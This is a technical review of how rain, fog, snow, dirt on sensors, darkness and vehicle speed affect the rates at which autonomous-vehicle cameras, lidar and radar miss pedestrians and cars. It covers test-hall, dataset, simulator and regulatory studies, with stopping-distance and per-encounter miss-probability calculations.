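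A wet road interferes with lidar and cameras even when no rain is falling. Tyres throw up spray behind each vehicle that is dense enough for a lidar to record as a solid object, and it hides vehicles and cyclists on the far side from both lidar and camera. The spray moves with the traffic, so a tracker may treat it as a real vehicle. A smooth film of water also reflects lidar pulses away from the sensor, which removes points from the road surface. Some of those pulses hit a car and return by the same route, creating a false image of the car below the road. The amount of spray depends on speed, traffic and water depth, so rainfall measurements alone aren't enough to predict it. Weihmayr and colleagues left spray for future work.

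### Drops, ice and dirt on the sensor

A drop on the windscreen does more harm than a drop in the air, because it is close to the lens and stays there. A drop 4 millimetres wide, 5 centimetres in front of a lens with a 3-millimetre opening, distorts all the light from a patch of the scene about 1.1 degrees across and some of the light from a patch about 8 degrees across. A pedestrian half a metre wide and 40 metres away spans only 0.7 degrees, so her full width fits within the smaller patch.

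A drop that stays in place can also hide the same person for many frames. When a car and a pedestrian move at steady speeds in straight lines towards a collision, the pedestrian stays at the same angle from the car's direction of travel, and so at the same place in the image. A pedestrian behind the drop therefore stays hidden until she is near enough to appear larger than it or a wiper removes it. This means that misses in successive frames are not independent, and a tracker may have to bridge many in a row.

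Dirt on a lidar's window weakens the signal on the way out and again on the way back, so a film that lets through 70% of the light leaves 49% of the echo. Radar works through dry dust and dry snow, but liquid water absorbs millimetre waves strongly, and a layer of water or slush on the radar's cover can weaken the signal more than the rain between the car and the pedestrian does.

Sensors can also be obscured in clear weather. Salt and mud dry on the sensor, ice melts slowly, and lenses mist over when a car leaves a warm garage. *S2R-Bench* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a dataset recorded around Beijing in winter, includes one category for roads after snowfall and another for images blurred by mist or dust. Wang, Yang and colleagues attribute the blurring to the difference between indoor and outdoor temperatures on snowy days. An operational design domain that excludes snow would still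 allow a car to drive the next morning with slush on its lidar. A safety case would therefore also need a miss rate for soiled sensors, or evidence that the car can clean them or detect the problem. Such miss rates are much scarcer than those for rain or darkness, partly because there is no agreed way to measure the amount of dirt.

### Measurements in a rain and fog hall

Weihmayr and colleagues made one of the few controlled comparisons of radar and lidar on a pedestrian target. In an indoor hall at CARISSMA, a vehicle-safety test centre in Ingolstadt, Germany, they stood an adult dummy side-on, as if crossing the road, at eight distances from 3 to 44 metres from a stationary car. They recorded five seconds of data at each distance in clear air, in rain of 16 and 98 millimetres an hour, and in fog with a visibility of 6 metres (varying from 5 to 7) and 20 metres (varying from 17 to 23).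 Meteorologists class even the lower rain rate as heavy.

The team judged detection by counting points, without a neural network. They counted the dummy as detected if the radar recorded at least one recurring point from it per scan on average, or at least ten for the lidar. They also scanned the hall without the dummy in the same weather and used those scans to correct the lidar's count for false points from raindrops. They did not correct the radar's count, which was higher than expected in the heaviest rain at distances up to 15 metres. Some of those points evidently came from the rain, so the higher count does not mean that the radar detected the dummy better.

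The team then built a model, called a weather filter, to predict the greatest distance at which a sensor can detect a pedestrian. The model first calculates the signal loss in the air from the rain rate or the visibility. It uses that loss to calculate the power that returns from a pedestrian at each distance, and finds the greatest distance at which this power still exceeds the sensor's detection limit. Finally, it multiplies the losses by coefficients fitted to the measurements in the hall. These coefficients are meant to account for effects the formulas omit, such as drops on the sensor and changes in how clothing reflects when wet.

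As expected from the physics, fog weakened the lidar far more than the radar, and rain weakened the radar slightly more than the lidar. The standard formulas came close to the fitted model for lidar in rain. For radar, they were wrong by about the same amount in every condition, including clear air, and one calibration factor corrected this. According to the text, the radar then needed no further adjustment for weather, but a table in the same paper lists other coefficients.

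The equation as printed makes the lidar loss, in decibels, five times as large as in the standard two-way formula, exp(−2σR). The coefficient of 0.199 for fog roughly cancels that factor, so on this reading the measurements support the standard formula and don't show that fog weakens lidar only a fifth as much as theory predicts. The coefficient for rain stayed close to 1, which by the same reasoning means that the fitted loss in rain is about five times the standard value. Water on the sensor could explain part of that difference, but so could errors elsewhere in the model.

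Weihmayr and colleagues conclude that the weather filter predicts detection range better than the unadjusted formulas. They show this in graphs but give no overall error figure. They tested the model on the same measurements they used to fit it, so some improvement was inevitable. When a sensor still detected the dummy at 44 metres, the hall was too short to measure the sensor's full range. The model is reasonable for estimating how a different sensor or different weather would change the range, but it doesn't give the probability that a detector will miss a person within that range.

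### Misses in real fog and snow

Most papers on real bad weather report average precision instead of a miss rate. Taylor and colleagues, whose night-time results appeared earlier, do report a miss rate. They ran a camera detector, without further training, on DAWN, a collection of real traffic photographs in fog, rain, snow and sandstorms. They chose one confidence threshold for all four kinds of weather, aiming to miss no more than 20% of the road users in an image on average. In fog, the detector missed 25.1%, and it exceeded the 20% limit in 98% of 200 random divisions of the images into a set for choosing the threshold and a set for testing it.

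Choosing a separate threshold for each kind of weather lowered the miss rate to about 19% in every condition, with 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image. Between 11% and 18% of road users were not detected at any usable threshold. A threshold suited to mixed weather can therefore be too strict for fog. These figures combine vehicles and people at all distances, so they do not give the chance of missing a pedestrian at 40 metres.

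Surprisingly, *Beyond the Snowflakes* (Yang and Bos, 2026) found that lidar detectors missed fewer cars as snowfall grew heavier, in both datasets it used. The study tested five detectors on recordings from real winters, one set from Michigan with 30,104 labelled cars and one from Canada. It sorted the scans by the number of points that came from falling snow, which in Michigan made up as much as 28% of a scan.

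Detection probably improved in heavier snow because cars returned more lidar points, while their distance showed no clear trend. Clean car paint is shiny and reflects many pulses away from the sensor, especially at shallow angles. Snow on the car scatters light in all directions, so more of it returns, and also makes the car slightly bigger. The falling snow itself did not improve detection. When Yang and Bos removed the snow points from the Michigan scans, average precision rose by 6.72% on average, although the same step made little difference in the Canadian data.

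This probably would not help a pedestrian much, because most clothing already scatters light in all directions and a walking person collects little snow. Yang and Bos tested only cars and left pedestrians for later work. *LiDAR Snowfall Simulation for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2022), which used 3,916 scans from real snowy conditions, also reports its main results for cars, although its dataset has labels for pedestrians and cyclists too. A developer who applied a lidar's results for cars in snow to pedestrians could underestimate the chance of missing one.

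A similar problem affects K-Radar, a dataset that many radar papers use to compare weather conditions. *RADE-Net* reports that lidar detectors perform best in normal weather and decline sharply in fog, rain, sleet and snow, while radar detectors appear to do better in bad weather than in good. *DinoRADE* (2026) attributes the radar result to how the labelled objects are distributed across weather conditions and distances. Pedestrians account for 1.6% of the training data in normal weather, 24% in fog, 28.4% in sleet and none in rain, and the foggy scenes are simple. Comparing pedestrian detection in fog and normal weather on this dataset therefore largely means comparing different scenes.

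These confounded comparisons leave open the possibility that bad weather causes misses and that lidar helps prevent them. *RAF* (2026) reports that, in adverse weather, adding lidar to one camera-and-radar detector raised its average precision from 41.5 to 66.4. Adding a camera to a lidar-and-radar detector helped less reliably, and one such design's three-dimensional score fell in five of seven weather conditions. *RAF* attributes this to the combined detector using images partly obscured by the weather as evidence. An extra sensor can thus increase misses if the software gives its data as much weight in snow as in sunshine.

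### Whether artificial weather predicts real misses

Developers can't schedule natural fog and cloudbursts, so they often simulate bad weather by spraying water in a hall, adding computed fog to clear photographs, or altering lidar scans as if snow were falling. Weihmayr and colleagues argue that being able to repeat a condition exactly matters more than the difference between artificial and natural weather. This is a good argument when comparing two sensors, but a much weaker one when estimating a miss rate, because a repeatable test can produce the same error every time.

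Artificial rain often differs from the rain it represents. Xia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall*, cite measurements from CARISSMA's outdoor rain field, where settings of 10, 25 and 50 millimetres an hour produced about 8.7, 17.4 and 31.2. At Cerema's platform, a setting of 175 produced 139. They also measured rainfall at another site, at 45 points in an area 2.4 metres wide and 7.2 metres long. At a single setting, the average rainfall along parallel lines through this area ranged from 6.4 to 15.8 millimetres an hour.

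The drops also differed from those in natural rain, where larger drops fall faster. The artificial rain contained many small, slow drops, probably because the nozzles broke the water into a mist. For a given amount of water, small drops block more light than large ones, so two showers with the same rainfall can affect a lidar differently. Xia and colleagues compared lidar readings from a dummy 20 metres away with recordings made in natural rain. On two of the six lines they examined, the number of points on the dummy and the strength of its echo were close to the natural range. On two others, the lidar recorded too many points on the dummy, and on the remaining two, the readings were near or below the bottom of the range. The same hall could therefore make a lidar seem better or worse than it would be in real rain, depending on where the dummy stood.

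In some halls, the artificial rain differs more visibly from natural rain. *LIBRE* (2020), a comparison of lidars, reports that most of them recorded the water from a chamber's sprinklers as vertical pillars. Natural rain has no such pillars, so a detector's false alarms or misses around them would be weak evidence of how it performs on the road. The natural-rain recordings that Xia and colleagues used for reference also stop at 20 millimetres an hour, so they can't be used to check results at 98.

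Artificial fog should be more faithful to real conditions than artificial rain, at least for cameras and lidar. Researchers can measure how much light the fog in a chamber transmits, as *A Benchmark for Lidar Sensors in Fog* (2019) describes for a test with mannequins of a child, a woman and a man. This measurement gives σ directly, and σ determines most of fog's effect on light. A rainfall rate, by contrast, does not determine the size of the drops. But fog in a chamber is unstable. *What happens to a ToF LiDAR in fog?* describes tests that began at a visibility of 10 metres and continued as the droplets evaporated, until visibility passed 300 metres. A miss during such a test should be recorded with the visibility at that moment, not the setting at the start.

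Computed fog has a weaker record. The usual method applies Koschmieder's law to each pixel of a clear photograph, using the distance to whatever the pixel shows and assuming the fog is equally dense everywhere. It leaves out patches of thicker fog, the glow of lamps and water on the lens. Taylor and colleagues describe a way of adapting a detector to such images that raised its score on artificial fog from 23.41 to 42.34 in the developers' tests. When Taylor and colleagues tried it on the real fog in DAWN, the detector scored slightly lower with the adaptation (20.41) than without it (21.44). This was one small test on a different set of photographs.

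Artificial snow can still be useful for training. *ReaLiTy and LADS* (2026) reports that lidar detectors performed better in real snow after training on a mix of real and generated snowy scans than after training on a mix of real snowy scans and clear ones. Because the test used real snow, this result doesn't depend on the simulation being accurate.

Wang and colleagues note that nearly all of these methods simulate snow without including ice, water and snow on the sensor or snow on the cars to be detected. Leaving out the buildup on the sensor makes the simulation too easy. The Michigan results suggest that leaving out the snow on the cars can make it too hard, at least for lidar. A miss rate from simulated snow could therefore be too low or too high, and only tests in real snow can show which.

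## Vehicle speed and the distance at which a road user is detected

*MTBF Model for AVs* (Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) argues that speed does not change a sensor's chance of missing an object at a given distance, because a pedestrian 40 metres away reflects the same light into a camera whether the car is travelling at 30 km/h or 100 km/h. (MTBF is mean time between failures, here the hours of driving between collisions.) But a faster car needs more room to stop, so it has to detect people farther away, where detectors miss more of them.

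Suppose a detector misses 1% of pedestrians at 20 metres and 15% at 70 metres. The relevant miss rate is 1% for a car that needs 20 metres to stop, but 15% for a car with the same detector travelling fast enough to need 70. Speed therefore determines which distance to use in P(miss | condition, distance).

Oboril and colleagues assume in their motorway calculations that the miss rate does not depend on speed. They acknowledge that this works only while the sensor's range exceeds the distance the car needs, and they consider the assumption reasonable because an automated vehicle should never drive too fast to meet that condition. To follow this rule, a vehicle must know how far it can detect people in the current light and weather.

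### Where speed does affect detection

Motion blur is one exception, though a small one on a straight road. A point x metres to the side of the camera's line of travel and d metres ahead appears f·x/d pixels from the centre of the image, where f is the focal length in pixels. As the car approaches at speed v, the point moves outwards, and during an exposure of τ seconds it smears over

blur = f · x · v · τ ÷ d².

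Driving fast blurs a pedestrian much less than turning does. With the 2,000-pixel focal length and 30-millisecond exposure used earlier, a pedestrian 20 metres ahead and 2 metres to the side is about 50 pixels wide in the image. The blur is about 4 pixels at 50 km/h and 8 pixels at 100 km/h. At 40 metres, it is a quarter as large.

Water matters more at higher speeds because tyres throw up more spray and a forward-facing lens cover sweeps through twice as much rain each second when the car's speed doubles, although the airflow may also clear some drops. A miss rate measured at 30 km/h on a wet road may therefore underestimate the miss rate at 100 km/h, even at the same distance from the pedestrian.

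Speed also changes how often a miss could cause harm. Oboril and colleagues used drone recordings of German motorways to estimate the share of time in which missing a vehicle ahead could lead to a crash. The share was 31% at 80 to 100 km/h, 18% at 100 to 130 km/h and 12% at 130 to 180 km/h, mainly because faster cars were less often closing in on a vehicle just ahead. A miss is more dangerous at higher speed, but situations where a miss could cause a crash aren't necessarily more frequent. These figures come from human drivers following other vehicles on motorways, so they can't be applied to pedestrians in a town.

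### Stopping distance

A car keeps moving at full speed v while its software processes the data and its brakes build up force. If this delay lasts t seconds, the car covers v·t metres. It then slows at a rate a, taking v/a seconds to stop at an average speed of v/2, which adds v²/(2a) metres. The stopping distance is therefore

d = v·t + v²/(2a),

with v in metres per second. The table uses a delay of 0.5 seconds. A deceleration of 7 m/s² represents hard braking on a dry road, and 4 m/s² represents a wet one.

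| Speed | Dry road | Wet road |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 9 m | 13 m |
| 50 km/h | 21 m | 31 m |
| 80 km/h | 46 m | 73 m |
| 100 km/h | 69 m | 110 m |
| 130 km/h | 111 m | 181 m |

Doubling the speed from 50 to 100 km/h more than triples the stopping distance, because the braking distance grows with the square of the speed. Rain adds about 50% to the stopping distance at 50 km/h and 60% at 100 km/h. It also shortens the distance at which a camera detects people, so the car is likely to detect them later even though it needs more room to stop.

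The assumptions affect the calculated stopping distance as much as the weather does. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) calculate a stopping distance of 50.7 metres at 30 mph (48 km/h) on wet asphalt. The assumptions in the table give 29 metres at the same speed. Vassilev and colleagues assume a one-second reaction time and a friction coefficient of 0.25, which corresponds to a deceleration of about 2.5 m/s². Other researchers use a similar value for snow.

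A car that detects someone slightly too late still hits them at a surprisingly high speed. Braking removes equal amounts of v², not of v, over each metre, so a car is still at half its initial speed with only a quarter of the braking distance left. The impact speed for a detection at distance D is

√(v² − 2a(D − v·t)).

At 50 km/h on a dry road, a car needs 21 metres to stop. If it detects a pedestrian at 15 metres, it hits her at 32 km/h, or at 41 km/h if the road is wet. At 100 km/h, a car that detects a stationary car at 60 metres, instead of the 69 it needs to stop, hits it at 40 km/h. As a first estimate for collisions between vehicles, Oboril and colleagues treat a speed difference above 30 km/h as enough to cause severe or fatal injuries.

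When a car approaches a vehicle moving in the same direction, the distance it needs to avoid a collision depends on the difference between their speeds. On a dry road, a car at 100 km/h approaching a lorry at a steady 80 km/h closes the gap by about 5 metres while slowing to the lorry's speed. If the lorry is stationary, the car needs 69 metres to stop. Stationary vehicles are therefore among the most difficult to detect early enough at motorway speeds.

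To avoid a pedestrian by braking, a car must detect her from farther away than its stopping distance, but this does not guarantee that it will brake, because she may still be on the pavement when braking has to start. At 100 km/h a car covers 69 metres in about 2.5 seconds. In that time a person walking at 1.5 metres a second moves 3.7 metres, roughly the width of a lane. The system therefore has to predict that she will step out, or brake for someone who may only be waiting.

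### The Perception Characteristics Distance study

Researchers seldom report detection distances in a form that can be compared with stopping distances. Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Characteristics Distance*, proposed a measure that allows this comparison and applied it to camera images recorded on the Virginia Smart Roads, a test facility that can produce artificial rain.

Their measure starts with a score for each image, the detector's confidence multiplied by the overlap between its box and the true one. A box with a confidence of 0.7 and an overlap of 0.8 scores 0.56. The calculation then has three steps:

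1. Fit a smooth curve through the scores to find the average score at each distance.
2. Find the distances at which the scatter around this curve changes significantly, and calculate the standard deviation within each of the resulting segments.
3. Treat the scores at each distance as normally distributed and find the greatest distance at which a score exceeds a chosen quality threshold with more than a chosen probability.

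In the paper's notation, the Perception Characteristics Distance (PCD) is

PCD = max{x : P(Y > y_thres) > p_thres},

where x is distance and Y is the score. Suppose the average score at 60 metres is 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.2. A score then exceeds 0.5 with a probability of 69%. That distance qualifies if the required probability is 50%, but not if it is 90%, which would need an average score of about 0.76.

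The PCD is the farthest distance that qualifies, even if the detector fails somewhere closer, which is a weakness for safety work. Scores usually fall steadily with distance, so this may seldom matter, but a developer should check for gaps before assuming that the detector is reliable at all shorter distances.

The images show a red saloon car and an adult-sized pedestrian dummy at distances from about 4 to 250 metres. Both targets were one lane to the side of the approaching car's path. Towers 10 metres apart produced the rain. The supplement to *Perception Characteristics Distance* gives two nominal rates, 20 and 40 millimetres an hour, while the main text gives only one, 64 millimetres an hour. The published results are not separated by rate, so they show the effect of heavy rain but not of any particular amount.

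The team recorded in daylight, in darkness, and in darkness with overhead LED street lights. They report camera results for four conditions, but the only ones in clear weather are from daytime. Without results from a dry night, readers cannot tell how much of the loss on a rainy night comes from the rain.

Jiang and colleagues ran five general-purpose detectors on the images without further training. They averaged the PCD over the range of both thresholds instead of choosing one pair. The table gives these averages in metres.

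| Target | Detector | Clear day | Rainy day | Rainy night | Rainy night, street lights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | Deformable DETR | 25 | 19 | 5 | 4 |
| Pedestrian | DyHead | 22 | 21 | 10 | 6 |
| Pedestrian | GLIP | 27 | 35 | 24 | 14 |
| Pedestrian | Grounding DINO | 22 | 13 | 14 | 10 |
| Pedestrian | YOLOX | 14 | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Car | Deformable DETR | 105 | 57 | 4 | 5 |
| Car | DyHead | 71 | 66 | 22 | 37 |
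| Car | GLIP | 60 | 43 | 37 | 34 |
| Car | Grounding DINO | 93 | 87 | 30 | 34 |
| Car | YOLOX | 73 | 52 | 24 | 32 |

On average, the five detectors detect the car at 80 metres on a clear day, 61 metres in daytime rain and 23 metres on a rainy night. For the pedestrian, the averages are 22, 19 and 12 metres. Deformable DETR detects the car at the longest distance of the five on a clear day but at the shortest on a rainy night, so a developer who chose a detector from clear daytime results could pick the worst one for a rainy night.

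Street lights increased the distance at which four of the five detectors detected the car, but reduced the distance at which all five detected the pedestrian dummy. The pedestrian result seems to conflict with the insurance institute's finding that emergency braking prevented about as many pedestrian crashes on lit roads as in daylight, and Jiang and colleagues do not explain it. The plastic poncho that kept the dummy dry may be part of the reason. Pilot tests showed that the poncho created a bright "halo" that made the dummy easier to see, and the team used it in dry weather too, so that the comparison would isolate the effect of rain. If headlamps produced more of that halo than overhead lights did, street lighting would appear to make detection worse. The poncho may also have made the detection distances longer than they would be for a pedestrian in ordinary clothes.

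GLIP detected the dummy from farther away in daytime rain than in clear weather, which shows that a difference of a few metres is weak evidence. Each condition has only about 230 to 350 images per target, taken in sequence, and consecutive images are nearly identical. The images of the dummy in daytime rain were also taken from farther away on average (153 metres, against 108 in clear weather).

Jiang and colleagues tested another five models, which outline an object's shape instead of drawing a box around it. All five scored zero for the pedestrian dummy on a rainy night, even close up, where the box detectors still found it in most images. Because all five failed at every distance, the cause could as easily be an error in the annotations or the evaluation as a real weakness, so the zeros are poor evidence about the weather.

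### From detection distance to a speed limit

A car can stop in time if its stopping distance does not exceed its detection distance D. Solving the stopping formula for speed gives

v = a · (√(t² + 2D/a) − t).

The next table gives the limit for the distances above, assuming the same 0.5-second delay and a deceleration of 7 m/s² on the clear day and 4 m/s² in rain. For each condition, it includes the detector with the longest distance and the one with the median distance of the five.

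| Condition | Pedestrian: best | Pedestrian: middle | Stationary car: best | Stationary car: middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 59 km/h | 52 km/h | 126 km/h | 103 km/h |
| Rainy day | 53 km/h | 37 km/h | 88 km/h | 70 km/h |
| Rainy night | 43 km/h | 26 km/h | 55 km/h | 43 km/h |
| Rainy night, street lights | 31 km/h | 18 km/h | 55 km/h | 53 km/h |

On these figures, the middle detector could support driving at 50 km/h among pedestrians on a clear day, but not in rain. The car needs 31 metres to stop from 50 km/h on a wet road, and only GLIP in daytime rain detects pedestrians from farther away than that.

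Rain lowers the permitted speed by shortening the detection distance and lengthening the braking distance. In daytime rain, the distance at which Deformable DETR detects the pedestrian falls from 25 to 19 metres. With dry-road braking, this would reduce the permitted speed from 56 to 47 km/h. The longer braking distance on a wet road reduces it further, to 37 km/h. Testing the camera in rain but assuming dry-road braking would therefore miss about half of the reduction.

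This table is unsuitable for setting actual speed limits because the averaged distances include very strict thresholds, which pull them down. At those thresholds, a detector that finds an object with only modest confidence scores poorly. On the clear day, Deformable DETR had an average precision of 0.947 for the car, counting a box as correct if its overlap was at least 0.5. Average precision cannot exceed recall, so the detector must have found the car in about 95% of the images. Half of those images were taken from more than 106 metres away, but the averaged distance is only 105 metres. With a low confidence threshold, a vehicle could therefore rely on this detector at a higher speed than the table suggests.

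Jiang and colleagues recommend low thresholds for emergency braking for pedestrians, because an early but uncertain detection is more useful than a late, precise one. However, their test accepted only the highest-scoring box of the right kind in each image, so it does not measure how many false alarms a low threshold would cause. A probability threshold of 0.3 is also a weak standard for "reliable" detection, because up to 70% of images at the limiting distance may fail to meet the detection criterion.

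Production systems use detectors trained for driving, often combined with radar, and may do much better. In the motoring association's 2025 tests, the Toyota avoided the dummy in all five night runs at 40 km/h, though the track was dry. The table is mainly useful for showing how sharply the permitted speed can fall in bad conditions, and that a detector can be adequate for detecting cars at a speed that is too high for detecting pedestrians.

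### Simulated fog, rain and low sun

A simulator can cover far more combinations of weather and light than a test track and can place a target at any distance. In a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Speed control methods for autonomous vehicles*, Guo (2025) used the CARLA driving simulator to measure detection distances and derive speed limits from them. Guo placed a red saloon at 5-metre intervals up to 120 metres from a camera and repeated this in fog, in rain and on wet roads, at 20 levels of intensity, by day, at night and under cloud.

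At a confidence threshold of 0.50, a detector trained on simulated bad weather detected the car at an average of 60 metres in the towns it had trained on and 51 metres in new ones, compared with 36 metres for an off-the-shelf detector. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 increased these distances to 65, 54 and 42 metres. In the worst conditions, intense rain or a wet road at night, the distance could fall below 20 metres.

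Guo then simulated braking on dry roads (friction coefficient 0.6), wet roads (0.4), snow (0.28) and ice (0.18) to find the highest speed at which the car could stop within its detection distance. This speed was 5 to 15 km/h higher in familiar towns than in new ones, and it differed by 20 to 25 km/h between a 5-degree descent and a 5-degree climb.

The comparison ignores the delay for sensing and processing, and uses only braking distance, so the speeds are somewhat too high. Guo's detection distance for intense rain in a new town is 34 metres. For that distance on a wet road, the basic formula gives 59 km/h without a delay and 52 km/h with a delay of half a second.

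Detectors trained on CARLA's simulated bad weather detected the car from farther away in moderate fog than in light fog, at least by day. Guo suggests that fog increases the contrast between the car and its background, but real fog reduces contrast at every distance, and the off-the-shelf detector did worse in fog, as expected. The improvement more likely comes from how CARLA draws fog and what the detectors learned from those images, which is why simulated fog needs checking.

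Vassilev and colleagues, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, tested a wider range of conditions in the same simulator. A car approached a stop sign at 30 mph while they varied cloud, rain, fog, and the height and direction of the sun, with three settings for each. They ran each combination with the sign in full view and with three degrees of obstruction, making 972 scenarios. A further 1,056 scenarios used more severe weather and other obstacles, including trees, graffiti and altered signs.

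Five detectors processed each image, and the team averaged their confidence in the stop sign, counting any score below 0.20 as zero. A scenario passed if this average reached 0.75 before the car was 25.55 metres from the sign, the stopping distance on a dry road, and stayed high afterwards. In clear weather with nothing blocking the sign, the average met these criteria comfortably.

Fog density and the sun's height affected performance most. Performance was worst in dense fog and darkness, when headlamp light has to cross the fog twice. Obstruction could also cause a failure on a clear day. When a parked ambulance partly hid the sign, the average confidence was almost zero at the stopping distance and reached 0.75 only within about 13.5 metres. At 30 mph a car travels 13.4 metres during the one-second reaction time that Vassilev and colleagues assume in their example, so it would have almost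 no time to brake before reaching the sign.

Detection confidence sometimes fell as the car approached. On a rainy night, with the ambulance in the same place, the average confidence rose to 0.68 at 16.5 metres, fell to 0.55 at 13.5 metres, and reached 0.75 only at about 12.5 metres. Such a drop could lead a car to start braking and then release the brakes, but a single detection distance does not show it.

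The sweep tested detection of stop signs, which have a fixed shape and colour and do not move. Pedestrians vary in clothing and posture, so a pedestrian detector could well respond differently to the same fog. The ranking also depends on the ranges chosen. The sun moved from below the horizon to high in the sky, while rain and fog ranged from none to about two-thirds of CARLA's maximum, on a scale that does not correspond to measured rainfall or visibility. The sweep therefore supports testing fog and darkness together, but it doesn't show that either matters more than rain on real roads.

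The pass mark was also too lenient in rain. Vassilev and colleagues used the dry-road stopping distance for every scenario, although their example for wet asphalt is nearly twice as long. If the detectors recognised the sign at 30 metres in heavy rain, the scenario would pass, but the team calculated that the car would need about 51 metres to stop. A few tests with a real vehicle also showed worse perception in difficult conditions, which confirms the trend but not the specific figures.

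### Euro NCAP's robustness layers

Official tests have begun to include some of this variation. Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars in Europe, added "robustness layers" to its 2026 rules for crash-avoidance systems. A carmaker first predicts how a car will perform in standard tests at various speeds and impact positions, and Euro NCAP checks a random selection. The robustness layers then vary the test conditions to discourage systems that perform well only in the standard tests.

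In *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP*, Perez, Aparicio and colleagues divide the layers into two groups, one for perception and one for the car's decisions. The perception layers cover darkness at 1 lux, glare from the sun or headlamps, rain, fog, dirt, ice, nearby clutter, and road users of unusual appearance. The decision layers vary such things as the driver's inputs and the target's speed or heading. The decision layers are generally tested on tracks, but carmakers can often use data from public roads to demonstrate performance under the perception layers. The strength of that evidence therefore depends on how much rain, fog and glare the carmaker's test drives happened to include.

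To test how the layers affect sensors, Perez and colleagues fitted a car with a production-grade camera and a long-range radar and tested the layers that suit a test track. Satellite positioning gave the target's true position to within 2 centimetres. For each 10-metre band of distance, they calculated the share of a sensor's outputs that reported the target. Subtracting this detection rate from one gives a miss rate for each band. The matching rule was lenient, because a detection counted if its error was within 5 metres or 15% of the true distance, so a detection at 100 metres could be 15 metres off.

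Darkness clearly reduced the camera's detection rate and made its estimates of distance and speed less accurate. Changing the target's heading also reduced the camera's detection rate beyond 100 metres. None of the layers affected the radar much. In tests with a crossing car, usually neither sensor detected it early enough to show the effect of a layer, because their view to the side was too narrow.

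Perez and colleagues, one of whom works for Euro NCAP, conclude that manufacturers can mostly meet the new requirements by adjusting control software, without buying more accurate sensors. This may be true for small changes in a target's speed or heading, but it is less convincing for darkness, where the camera itself performed much worse. The targets were also cars, which return a much stronger radar echo than pedestrians do, so the results do not show that radar can make up for the camera's poorer performance when the target is a pedestrian. The team did not test rain, fog or dirt, which it expects to have a significant effect.

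### The US braking standard

In the United States, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) No. 127 requires automatic emergency braking on new cars and light trucks. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) adopted the standard in May 2024 and set a compliance deadline of September 2029. The systems must detect pedestrians both in daylight and in the dark, where insurance researchers found no reduction in pedestrian crashes from earlier systems. NHTSA projects that the standard will save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year.

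AftermarketNews' *NHTSA Issues New Standard for Automatic Emergency Braking* reports that a car must brake automatically at any forward speed above 6.2 mph (10 km/h) when a collision with a pedestrian or a vehicle ahead is imminent. A car can meet this requirement and still collide. For example, at 100 km/h on a dry road, a car that begins to react 40 metres from a stationary vehicle hits it at about 72 km/h.

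NHTSA has already changed the details of the tests once. Its *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) corrected an error in the scenario in which a pedestrian crosses from behind an obstruction, and clarified the rules for warning lights and sounds.

The standard is also being challenged in a federal appeals court. Nelson Mullins, a US law firm, reports in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* that the court put the case on hold in February 2025 while the Department of Transportation reviewed the standard. According to the analysis, which covers events up to a status report of 23 March 2026, the 2029 deadline is still in place, but the case and any new rulemaking could affect what manufacturers must do.

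## From missed frames to a missed road user

Most of the miss rates so far are the share of frames in which the system missed a road user, or the share of people it missed across separate images. An encounter, meaning a car's whole approach to one road user, spans many frames, and a miss in one of them is usually harmless. At 40 km/h and 10 frames a second, the car moves 1.1 metres between frames and a walking pedestrian moves about 15 centimetres. If the detector misses her in one frame, the tracker estimates her new position from her earlier movement, and the car keeps braking for her.

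This estimate gets worse with each consecutive missed frame, and eventually the tracker deletes her track. If it never deleted tracks, the car would brake for people who had already walked away. Safety therefore depends on the probability of missing someone for long enough to cause a crash. That probability can be thousands of times lower than the miss rate per frame, or about equal to it, depending on how the misses are spread over encounters.

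### Fourteen misses in 55 frames

Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, calculated this probability for a car approaching a stopped car, as an example for their safety-case template. The approaching car travels at 40 km/h, and its lidar detector processes 10 frames a second. With comfortable braking, the car stops in about 5.5 seconds, or 55 frames, and leaves a gap of 4 metres.

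The tracker deletes the stopped car after 9 consecutive missed frames, and the approaching car then stops braking. Using physics and simulation, the team found that a 0.48-second interruption in braking at the worst moment makes a crash unavoidable, even if the car then brakes as hard as it can. An interruption that long takes 5 more missed frames, so a crash requires at least 14 misses in total.

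If every frame has the same probability p of a miss, and the misses are independent of one another, the probability of 14 or more in 55 frames is

P = Σ C(55, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)⁵⁵⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 14 to k = 55,

where C(55, k) is the number of ways to choose k frames out of 55. To estimate p, the team ran the detector on frames from KITTI, a driving dataset from the German city of Karlsruhe in clear summer daylight. They put scenes with more than 10 objects within 40 metres in a separate "crowded" group. For each group they used the upper end of a 99% confidence interval instead of the measured miss rate.

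| Scenes | Frames tested | Measured miss rate | Upper bound on p | Bound per encounter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,479 | 0.052 | 0.067 | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ (1 in 87,000) |
| Crowded | 67 | 0.045 | 0.110 | 2.06 × 10⁻³ (1 in 485) |

The bound on p is 1.64 times as high in crowded scenes, but the bound per encounter is about 180 times as high. A crash needs at least 14 misses. Each miss is 1.64 times as likely, so 14 of them multiply the probability by 1.64¹⁴, or about 1,000. Detection is slightly less likely in the other 41 frames, which lowers the factor to about 150. Including cases with more than 14 misses raises it to about 180.

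The team assumed, pessimistically, that the car meets a stopped vehicle at every junction and that junctions are 500 metres apart. At 40 km/h that makes 80 encounters an hour, so the bound is one crash in about 1,100 hours for ordinary scenes and one in 6 hours for crowded scenes.

This is poor evidence that crowds are dangerous, because the higher bound comes from only 67 frames, three of which the detector missed. If the formula uses the measured rates instead of the bounds, the probability is about 6 × 10⁻⁷ for ordinary scenes and 1 × 10⁻⁷ for crowded ones, so the crowded scenes look safer. The example is better evidence that a small change in the per-frame miss rate can greatly change the per-encounter probability.

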